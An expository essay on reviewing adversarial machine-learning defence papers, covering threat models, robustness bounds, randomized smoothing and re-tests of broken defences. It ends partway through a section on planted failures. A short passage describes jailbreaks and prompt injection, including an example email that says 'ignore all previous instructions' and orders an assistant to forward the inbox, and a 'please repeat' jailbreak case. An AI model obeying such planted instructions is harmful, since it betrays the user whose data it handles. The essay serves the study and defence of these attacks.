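# How defence papers in adversarial machine learning should be judged: complete coverage or partial progress

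## Attacks, defences and how defence papers are reviewed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to make machine-learning models fail on purpose, and of how to stop other people from doing so. Its literature consists largely of attack papers, whose main contribution is a way to make a model or a defence fail, and defence papers, whose main contribution is a way to prevent, detect or limit such failures. (Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted 1,162 publications by nearly the same rule.)

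Researchers disagree about what a defence paper should have to show to be published at a conference. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, complained that defence papers seemed to get accepted only if they claimed that the defence works in all threat models, meaning roughly against every kind of attacker. Carlini wrote that good papers with narrower claims never got in, and that the papers with sweeping claims were basically all wrong. The reviewers' attitude is understandable, though, because an attacker will target a defence's weakest point, and a defence that stops only some attacks may therefore protect nobody.

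### Attacks on classifiers and on language models

The best-studied attack is the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. Typically the attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to a fixed list of classes) labels correctly and changes the pixels slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong label but a person sees little or no difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of the field, mentions stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs.

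Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought two further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by rewriting the request as a scene in a spy novel. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model processes for its user. For example, someone might send an email that says "ignore all previous instructions" and orders the recipient's assistant program to forward the whole inbox. The attack succeeds if the program forwards it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attacker is trying to defeat, which are the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

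### The threat model

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

Goals vary among both attackers and defenders. An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

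An attacker's capabilities need a limit, since an attacker who can do anything could rewrite the model's memory or swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The attack space is everything the attacker may do within that limit. For images, the limit is usually a small maximum distance $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, between the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $x'$. The attacker may use any $x'$ with $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance. $\mathcal{D}$ is most often one of the $\ell_p$ norms, a family of formulas for combining the changes to individual pixel values into a single number. The pictures within the budget then form an $\ell_p$ ball around $x$.

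Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the popular bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps in either direction. Under $\ell_2$, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under $\ell_0$, it is the number of values that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

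The choice of norm affects whether an attack falls within a defence's threat model. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each contains 3,072 numbers. If these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every one by 8/255 produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. This is outside the threat model of a defence claimed to be robust only up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5. Carlini and colleagues use a similar case to define a break as a demonstration that a defence fails within its claimed threat model. They write that an attack outside the threat model may be important and well worth publishing, but is not a break.

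Real attackers have no reason to stay inside an $\ell_p$ ball, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The budget also cannot be very large, because with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

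A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), and can compute how the output responds to any change in the input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a probability for every possible answer or just the answer. In both cases, the working assumption is that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about cryptography in 1883. The principle allows small secrets that behave like a cryptographic key, meaning that they are easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector that it adds to every output does not, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output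 from the observed one.

If the attacker knows the defence, a fair test needs adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of known attacks, takes less work, but its results can be very different. Most attacks on image classifiers compute the gradient, the direction in pixel space along which the model's error grows fastest, and take many small steps in that direction. A defence can distort the gradient, by design or by accident, without removing any of the images that fool the model. Standard attacks then fail, but an attacker who knows about the distortion can still find those images by estimating the direction from repeated queries or optimising a different function. Carlini and colleagues therefore rate tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". Nasr and colleagues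 found that static evaluation was still common for language-model defences in 2025, with researchers reusing a stored list of prompts that had worked on an earlier model.

Carlini attached a warning to the 2020 complaint that defenders may choose their threat model, even a rather constrained one, but not the attack. Defenders can legitimately promise protection only against pixel changes of up to 8/255, but the promise then has to hold for every method of finding such changes, including methods invented after the paper came out.

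### Why a robustness figure is only a bound

Write $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The worst-case loss within a given budget is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The formula takes the model's highest loss under any permitted alteration of each picture, then averages these losses over pictures from the data distribution $\mathcal{X}$.

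The average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, but the maximum is hard to find. For the 3,072-number picture above, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each number, which makes about $10^{3780}$ permitted pictures, far too many to try. Random sampling is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Attack algorithms search far more efficiently, but when one finds no failure, this usually does not prove that none exists.

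Researchers mostly report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. (With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it equals one minus the formula above.) Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 30 of those 90, attack B fools it on 35, and 20 pictures are in both groups. Together the attacks succeed on 30 + 35 − 20 = 45 pictures, which leaves 90 − 45 = 45 classified correctly, so robust accuracy is at most 45%.

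A paper that listed the same two attacks separately would report 60% and 55%. Both numbers overstate the model's robustness, because an attacker can use whichever method works on a given picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting picture by picture. Even the 45% is only an upper bound, since a stronger third attack could lower it and no attack could raise it. Most papers on language models report attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. That rate is a lower bound, because a better attacker may succeed more often.

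Attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof. The case for an empirical defence rests on the failure of the attacks tried so far, whereas a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given limit succeeds on given inputs. If a proof covered 30 of the 100 pictures in the example, the true robust accuracy would be between 30% and 45%. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where possible, but in 2019 the best empirical defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything provable. The proofs also applied only to the specific pictures tested, not to new ones.

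Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why language models lack much of this apparatus. The $\ell_p$ ball made sense for images because the right answer depends on the image, so changing a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak succeeds whenever the model produces harmful text, whatever the input, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Without an agreed bound on the attack space, there is no obvious set over which to take the maximum and very little to prove.

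Success is also harder to recognise. Evaluators commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Some attacks technically work but reveal nothing, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has just typed in. Two papers that report the same attack success rate may therefore have measured quite different things.

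### What a reviewer has to go on

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which select papers by peer review on a fixed calendar. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references and appendices. The reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have their own papers under review at the same time. Under the 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), they score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, the paper as a whole from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new results there, such as results against an attack a reviewer suggested, but they cannot submit a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original version. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, leads the discussion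 and recommends acceptance or rejection.

Under the separate reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. The guidelines include special guidance for theory, work on a specific real-world use, early concepts and negative results, but none for defences. According to the handbook, authors should generally benefit from being open about limitations. Under these written criteria, a narrow claim that is honestly labelled should therefore do little harm to a paper's chances. But the handbook also reserves the top score for "groundbreaking impact" and gives limited evaluation as an example of a reason to reject. A reviewer who finds a defence too narrow can easily cite either.

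Reviewers also have little time. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355 (27.4%). Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. NeurIPS (2026) set a four-week review period, from May 29 to June 25, for its 2026 conference.

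Four weeks is not long enough to attack several defences properly, especially for someone with another job. Carlini and three experienced colleagues had just spent two months breaking thirteen. The work goes much more slowly without working code. Carlini and colleagues report that when three researchers tested the defences ICLR had accepted in 2018, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than evaluating the rebuilt versions. A reviewer may well have no code, because NeurIPS encourages authors to submit it but does not require it. Even when code is submitted, reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material. The handbook also forbids reviewers to share a submission or its code with any language model that the conference has not approved, so they cannot simply pass the job to an AI coding agent.

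Security conferences have gone further on code. For the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to give reviewers their code, data and models through anonymous links within three days of the paper deadline, or explain in the paper why they cannot. The rule is recent, since USENIX (2026) listed availability during review among the changes for the previous edition. It removes the need to rebuild a defence from its description, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack.

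Reviewing a defence paper properly takes a specialist, and there are not many. Carlini estimated that each of the three big machine-learning conferences received between fifty and a hundred defence submissions around 2020, and thought it very likely that at least one or two would go to reviewers with no experience of evaluating such work.

A reviewer can still catch some faults from the tables alone, using checks listed by Carlini and colleagues. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, a larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, and with an unlimited budget every attack should succeed on every picture. If a paper's results violate one of these, the most likely explanation is that the attack was faulty, and the reported robust accuracy is of little use to the reviewer. Passing the checks is less informative than failing one, because Carlini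 and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on their list.

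## What complete coverage means

Researchers who ask for complete coverage can mean three things. Coverage within scope means a defence holds against every attack inside its stated threat model. Coverage of all threat models means it holds against every plausible kind of attacker, including ones the authors never considered. Coverage across systems means it works on many models and datasets without making the models much less useful.

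Carlini complained in 2020 that reviewers wanted defences to cover all threat models. He also warned that defenders may choose the threat model but not the attack, so a defence must still cover every attack within its chosen threat model. Zhang objects to the demand for coverage across systems. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attacker adaptations, and to preserve usefulness, efficiency and sometimes fairness.

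### A defence that is complete only within its scope

Randomized smoothing, a certified defence for image classifiers, has coverage within scope and clearly lacks coverage of all threat models. It starts from any ordinary classifier $f$. To label a picture $x$, the defence makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

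Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then gives the same label to every picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

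where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so $f$ cannot behave very differently on them. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two classes, a shift of length $\|\delta\|$ can lower the original label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ but no further. In the example, a shift of 0.5 could lower that probability from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. Lowering it to 50% would take a shift of at least 0.64.

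Nothing in this argument depends on how the attacker finds the shift, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. (A computer can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so each certificate has some chance of being wrong, but the user can make that chance as small as they like.) On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier without attack |
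| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

No attack within a radius of 0.5 can push accuracy on the test pictures below 49%. The coverage is complete because it includes every attack within that radius, even though the classifier still gets many pictures wrong.

The guarantee covers only small changes. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255, the popular $\ell_\infty$ bound, produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. A better proof would not help much without more information about $f$, because Cohen and colleagues also showed that for any change larger than $R$, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would let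 the label change.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) deliberately went outside the ball with their Shadow Attack, which has no $\ell_2$ limit. It penalises changes that people would notice, such as rough textures, shifts in overall colour, and different changes to the red, green and blue values. The remaining changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can add up to a large $\ell_2$ distance and still look natural. The attack pushes hundreds of noisy copies of the image together towards the same wrong label, so the smoothed classifier assigns that label with high confidence.

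On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every test picture for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the wrong labels had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unmodified pictures. The ImageNet results were weaker. At the two higher noise levels, the attack pictures had smaller radii than unmodified ones (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04), although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computing time.

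All these certificates could still be correct, because a certificate means that nearby pictures get the same label, not that the label is right. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. They warn against treating a large certified radius as evidence that the classifier has labelled the picture correctly.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Despite their paper's title, Ghiasi and colleagues did not "break" randomized smoothing in the sense Carlini and colleagues defined in 2019, because the attack images fell outside the defence's stated threat model.

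Only the pictures an attack produces count, not its name. If a paper claims robustness up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, an $\ell_\infty$ attack that changes all 3,072 values of a small picture by 0.1 goes far beyond the limit. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that changed only 225 values by 0.1 would count as a break, because the distance would be exactly 1.5.

An attack inside a defence's threat model shows that the paper's claim is false, while an attack outside it shows that a true claim has less practical value than readers may have assumed. Mixing up the two makes it hard to tell which papers were wrong. A reviewer made this complaint in a published NeurIPS review (2020) of a paper that attacked a series of defences, and asked for a description of the adversary each defence assumed, followed by an attack within that description.

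The obvious worry is that defenders could choose a threat model so feeble that nobody could ever break the defence. Carlini and colleagues try to prevent this in several ways:

- If the authors justify the defence on security grounds, the threat model should realistically describe some adversary, and the authors should justify any $\ell_p$ bound.
- The threat model may limit what the attacker changes but not how the attacker searches. Few reasonable attackers could run 100 steps of a gradient search but not 1,000.
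- The attacker has to know about the defence. Carlini and David Wagner had used an unaware attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even then, and the 2019 guidelines ask people to stop citing that work in support of the assumption.

The guidelines also tie the breadth of testing to the breadth of the claim. Authors who claim that their defence improves general robustness should test it on rotated and shifted images, common image corruptions, and random noise, without training on any of these. Authors who set out to resist only $\ell_\infty$ changes don't need these tests. Authors whose method works only on images should say so, and others should briefly consider at least one other domain, such as audio. Under these rules, a reviewer can reasonably ask for coverage of many threat models only if the authors claimed robustness that broad.

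Coverage across systems is harder to turn into a rule because it is partly a matter of degree. Randomized smoothing is widely applicable. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. But stronger noise lowers accuracy, as the last column of the table shows, and whether a fall from 67% to 44% is acceptable depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are very unlikely and errors on them do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much.

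### Why one example settles the matter for attacks only

An attack paper and a defence paper make opposite kinds of claim. If $A$ is the attack space, they are

$$\text{attack: } \exists\, a \in A \text{ that succeeds} \qquad\qquad \text{defence: } \forall\, a \in A,\ a \text{ fails}$$

One successful attack proves the claim on the left and refutes the one on the right. Failed attacks prove the claim on the right only if they exhaust $A$. This is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". After months of building a defence, researchers have to try as hard as they can to break it, and only the failure of a serious attempt gives anyone a reason to believe it works.

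Sometimes a single image is enough to refute a defence's claimed accuracy. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. Carlini could reject that number without running any code, because the budget lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey image. With ten possible digits, no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time.

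One picture that fools the model is usually not enough to refute a robustness claim. A claim of 60% robust accuracy already allows for failure on 40% of pictures, so refuting it takes an attack method that works on more than 40%. Finding one such method is still much less work than ruling out all of them.

The attack paper has this advantage, but it proves very little. Zhang gives the example of gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that people share when they train a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example. A success in that case proves that data can leak, but not that it leaks in ordinary use. An attack paper that claims a general threat to deployed systems is also making a broad claim, which one favourable case does not establish.

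*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, by Goodfellow and Papernot, adds two difficulties that come more from machine learning than from logic. A defended model has to produce good outputs for every possible input, while models normally work well on only a tiny fraction of them. Finding an adversarial example also means solving an optimisation problem that theorists do not know how to describe well, so it is hard to prove that a defence rules out any set of solutions. Goodfellow and Papernot compare the defences of the time to a game of whack-a-mole. Models trained on adversarial examples that were quick to compute, made in one step, usually resisted new examples of that kind but usually failed against ones made in many steps.

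Randomized smoothing later avoided the theoretical difficulty, because its proof treats the network as a black box and does not require analysing the optimisation problem. So researchers can prove a universal claim about a defence, but not by testing alone.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that people can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. A claim that a measure is sufficient for security is therefore testable, since one successful attack refutes it, but a claim that a measure is necessary is not, since refuting it would require a system that lacks the measure and is observably secure. For example, Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that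 such passwords are insecure.

Herley was writing about computer security in general, but the argument seems to apply to peer review too. Defence authors claim that their method is sufficient against certain attacks, and anyone can test that claim. Suppose a reviewer says that a defence is worthless unless it also withstands rotated images. An experiment can show whether the defence fails on rotated images, but it can't show that a defence with this weakness is still secure enough. Herley concludes that such requirements can only accumulate, because a newly observed or merely speculated attack can add one but no observation can remove one.

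Requirements that accumulate this way may also become impossible to satisfy together. Using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop one breach from affecting the others. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords who treats this as necessary must memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. It is unclear whether the demands on image defences conflict this badly, but smoothing's accuracy losses suggest that they conflict somewhat.

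The reviewer may still be right. A real attacker may well switch to rotations once pixel noise stops working, and an untestable claim can still be true. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. A reviewer would do this by naming an attacker who would use the gap and describing the harm that would follow.

### The comparison with cryptography

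An encryption scheme also has to withstand every attack, and cryptographers have done far better at this than machine-learning researchers. In the 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called the encryption standard AES "basically perfect" and contrasted it with adversarial-example defences, which undergraduates were still breaking after more than six years of research. Goodfellow and Papernot also thought that defenders had the advantage in cryptography, given reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation.

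A proof's coverage is complete only within its assumptions. Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to. Herley notes that its security proof assumes a certain mathematical problem is too hard to compute. Under that assumption, the proof covers every eavesdropper with limited computing power, whatever method they use. Cryptographers do not claim that it covers all threat models. In *Provable Security in the Real World*, Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) warn that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the existing formal analyses. For example, a proof may ignore how long decryption takes, which a real attacker can measure.

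So the success of cryptography is not a precedent for demanding that one defence handle every threat model. It does not fully justify $\ell_p$ defences either, because a hardness assumption, if true, limits what attackers can do, whereas an $\ell_2$ budget only works if they choose to respect it. Ghiasi and colleagues exceeded that budget with ordinary optimisation software. A proof with the same logical form therefore gives much less protection in practice when it relies on such a budget.

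The proofs also differ in what they cover. Carlini and colleagues observe that certificates for particular pictures do not prove a classifier correct in the way that a cryptographic algorithm can be proved correct. Smoothing partly addresses this because a user can compute a certificate for any new picture, but the certificate does not establish that the label is correct.

Machine learning does have one guarantee closer to the cryptographic kind, called differential privacy. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if its output reveals little about any one person's data. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that this guarantee requires no assumptions about the attacker's knowledge or capabilities, so it also covers future attacks. It protects privacy but does not by itself ensure that a classifier gives the right answer.

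### When the attack space has no bound

Coverage within scope demands less than coverage of all threat models only if the scope excludes something. For image classifiers, the perturbation budget does this, but Rando and colleagues found no agreed equivalent for language models. If the threat model lets a user type anything, a defence that is complete within its scope must withstand role-play, social engineering, very long prompts, gibberish strings found by an optimiser, and whatever attacks people devise next. This is most of what coverage of all threat models would require.

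The two demands remain partly separate because authors can still limit the attacker's access. An attacker who can only send prompts is weaker than one who can download the model and train it further, and some researchers now try to build models that resist even the second kind of attacker. This threat model makes sense for a language model because the attacker wants harmful information and does not care whether the model keeps its other abilities. It would be silly for an image classifier, since the attacker could just train it to be inaccurate.

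Researchers could also restrict the prompts. Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length or to bounded changes to a sentence. They say the field has largely avoided such artificial problems, and one explanation they consider is that researchers now prefer to study real attackers, who would ignore the limits.

Another possible approach is to restrict outputs rather than inputs. An assistant program that cannot send email cannot forward anyone's inbox, whatever instructions an attacker plants. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar argument for jailbreaks, that never producing certain outputs may be easier than labelling every picture correctly. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions. This reply is convincing for dangerous knowledge but weaker for an action such as forwarding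 email, because anyone can check whether it happened.

Rando and colleagues discuss a hard case in which the prompt is "please repeat" followed by a harmful text. Suppose a developer claims that no prompt will make a model output instructions for building explosives. If an attacker pastes in such instructions, asks the model to repeat them, and it does, this single example refutes the claim, because the prompt is in the attack space and the output is forbidden. It does so even though the attacker already had the instructions. Rando and colleagues regard such attacks as trivial, and say there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid.

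The developer could accept the refutation and stop the model from repeating, translating or summarising any dangerous text. The claim might then be true, but the model would be useless to a moderator who needs a threatening post translated. The developer would have increased coverage within scope by reducing coverage across systems.

Excluding prompts that already contain the harmful text would bound the attack space again, but it would also rule out some serious attacks. For example, an attacker could paste in instructions with one step missing and ask the model to fill it in, which is a serious attack if that step is the hard part.

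A better repair is probably to change the attacker's goal, so that an attack succeeds only if the output gives the attacker something harmful they did not already have. This excludes the repeated text but still counts the missing step as a success. But someone then has to compare the output with the prompt and guess what the attacker knew, which is a much less precise test than checking whether a classifier's output was "cat".

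The right goal also depends on what the developer is worried about. If the worry is that a company's public chatbot will post abuse under the company's name, then getting the chatbot to repeat a pasted insult is a successful attack, because it doesn't matter who wrote the abuse first.

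## How published defences have failed

Reviewers have good reason to doubt a new defence. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly tested published defences against stronger attacks and found most of them much weaker than their papers reported. But these studies chose their defences in different ways, so some are better evidence than others about the typical defence paper.

### Detectors and the attackers who know about them

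By 2017, attempts to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose detectors.

Six of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than expected, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. One caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version they managed to train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

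An attacker who knew about the detector could beat all ten detectors by treating the classifier and the detector as one system and searching for a picture that fooled both. One method gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the pictures made by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change to the pictures only had to grow from 2.05 to 2.26.

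The best detector ran each picture through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of the network, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times larger to evade it, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten methods that was "not completely broken".

The study mostly measured how much an attacker had to change a picture, rather than accuracy within a budget that the original papers had claimed to withstand. It also tested two of the detectors on CIFAR-10, where their inventors had never claimed robustness. It is therefore better evidence that detection is hard than that particular papers made false claims.

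### Gradient masking

Many defences look strong because of gradient masking, where the model gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Values of 0.419, 0.42 and 0.421 all become 0.4. Tiny changes like these don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point. But a change of 8/255, the usual limit on an attacker's changes, takes 0.42 to about 0.451, which rounds to 0.5, so the attacker can still alter the rounded picture that the model classifies.

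The attacker can get around the rounding step by computing the gradient as if rounding did not occur, then checking each result against the real defence. The gradient's direction is slightly wrong each time, but over many iterations it is usually good enough for the attack to succeed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a general version of this trick and used it on defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof, so they could not have favoured those that looked weak. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the threat model its own paper set.

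Besides rounding and similar operations, they found two other sources of masking:

- **Randomness.** One defence randomly resized and padded each picture, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. The original paper dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.
- **Very long computations.** Another defence used a second network to clean up each picture in many successive steps. Gradients through a chain that long tend to shrink to nothing or blow up. The paper reported 46% accuracy, and an attack that skipped the chain when computing gradients left 9%.

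The original results sometimes suggested that the evaluation was flawed. A defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. Full access should never make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack was evidently faulty.

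The claims of the other two papers held up. Both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. The better defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The other kept about 15% at half that budget. This was close to what its paper had claimed, because its developers had run a strong attack themselves and reported the poor result. However, later researchers found masked gradients in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, under some settings, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing.

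### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

Researchers responded to these results by testing their defences against adaptive attacks more often. Almost none of the defence papers in the 2017 study had included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, choosing only one wherever several seemed likely to fail in the same way. They broke all thirteen without needing any new techniques.

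Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5% for a group of networks with a voting scheme based on error-correcting codes. For another group of networks, it fell from 48% to 26% when Tramèr and colleagues merely tripled the step size of the original attack, and eventually to zero. A detector that had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks caught none when retested.

The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the fact that all of them failed does not tell us the failure rate for defences in general. A broader test had somewhat milder results. According to *Auto-ART*, a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, run on more than fifty defended models, often found accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure. Still, the thirteen defences were varied enough that one bad idea is unlikely to explain all the failures. The re-tests are also unlikely to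 be mistaken, since anyone can check whether a given picture fools a model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of every defence, and all acknowledged that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

Carlini was concerned that the defences were failing in the same way as in 2018. He worried most that the papers contained long arguments that their results did not come from masked gradients, when he had concluded that they did.

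A defence that fell from 57% to 20% might still have been worth publishing with a smaller claim. Tramèr and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they write that most of the thirteen did not increase robustness even partially. Attacks brought the defended models down to the accuracy of a comparable model without the defence. Some defences even made things worse when researchers added them to adversarial training, as these results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 show:

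| Addition to adversarial training | Original attack | Stronger attack | Adversarial training alone | Re-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 50% | 0.16% | over 40% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture) | 50% | 32% | over 40% | Tramèr and colleagues |
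| Mixup inference (blends the picture with others) | 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The likely reason is that adversarial training depends on finding strong adversarial examples. If the added component masks the gradient, the training attack finds only weak examples, and the model doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

Some defences failed only partly. Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 13% to 15% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 35% under the original one. Tramèr and colleagues traced the remaining accuracy to the underlying classifier. Even after removing the rest of the defence, they could not reduce the classifier's accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. They found this "quite remarkable". A reviewer would have been right to reject ME-Net's headline number, but the defence did have a small real effect. Tramèr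 and colleagues say they do not consider all these techniques worthless.

### Planting failures to test the attack

Authors who try to break their own defence can still fail to notice that it is weak, so a reviewer needs some way to tell whether the model is robust or the attack was just too weak to break it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that the default assumption should be that a defence does not work. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to an error in it, without proving that the theorem is false. By convention, however, a critic of a defence has to produce adversarial examples that break it.

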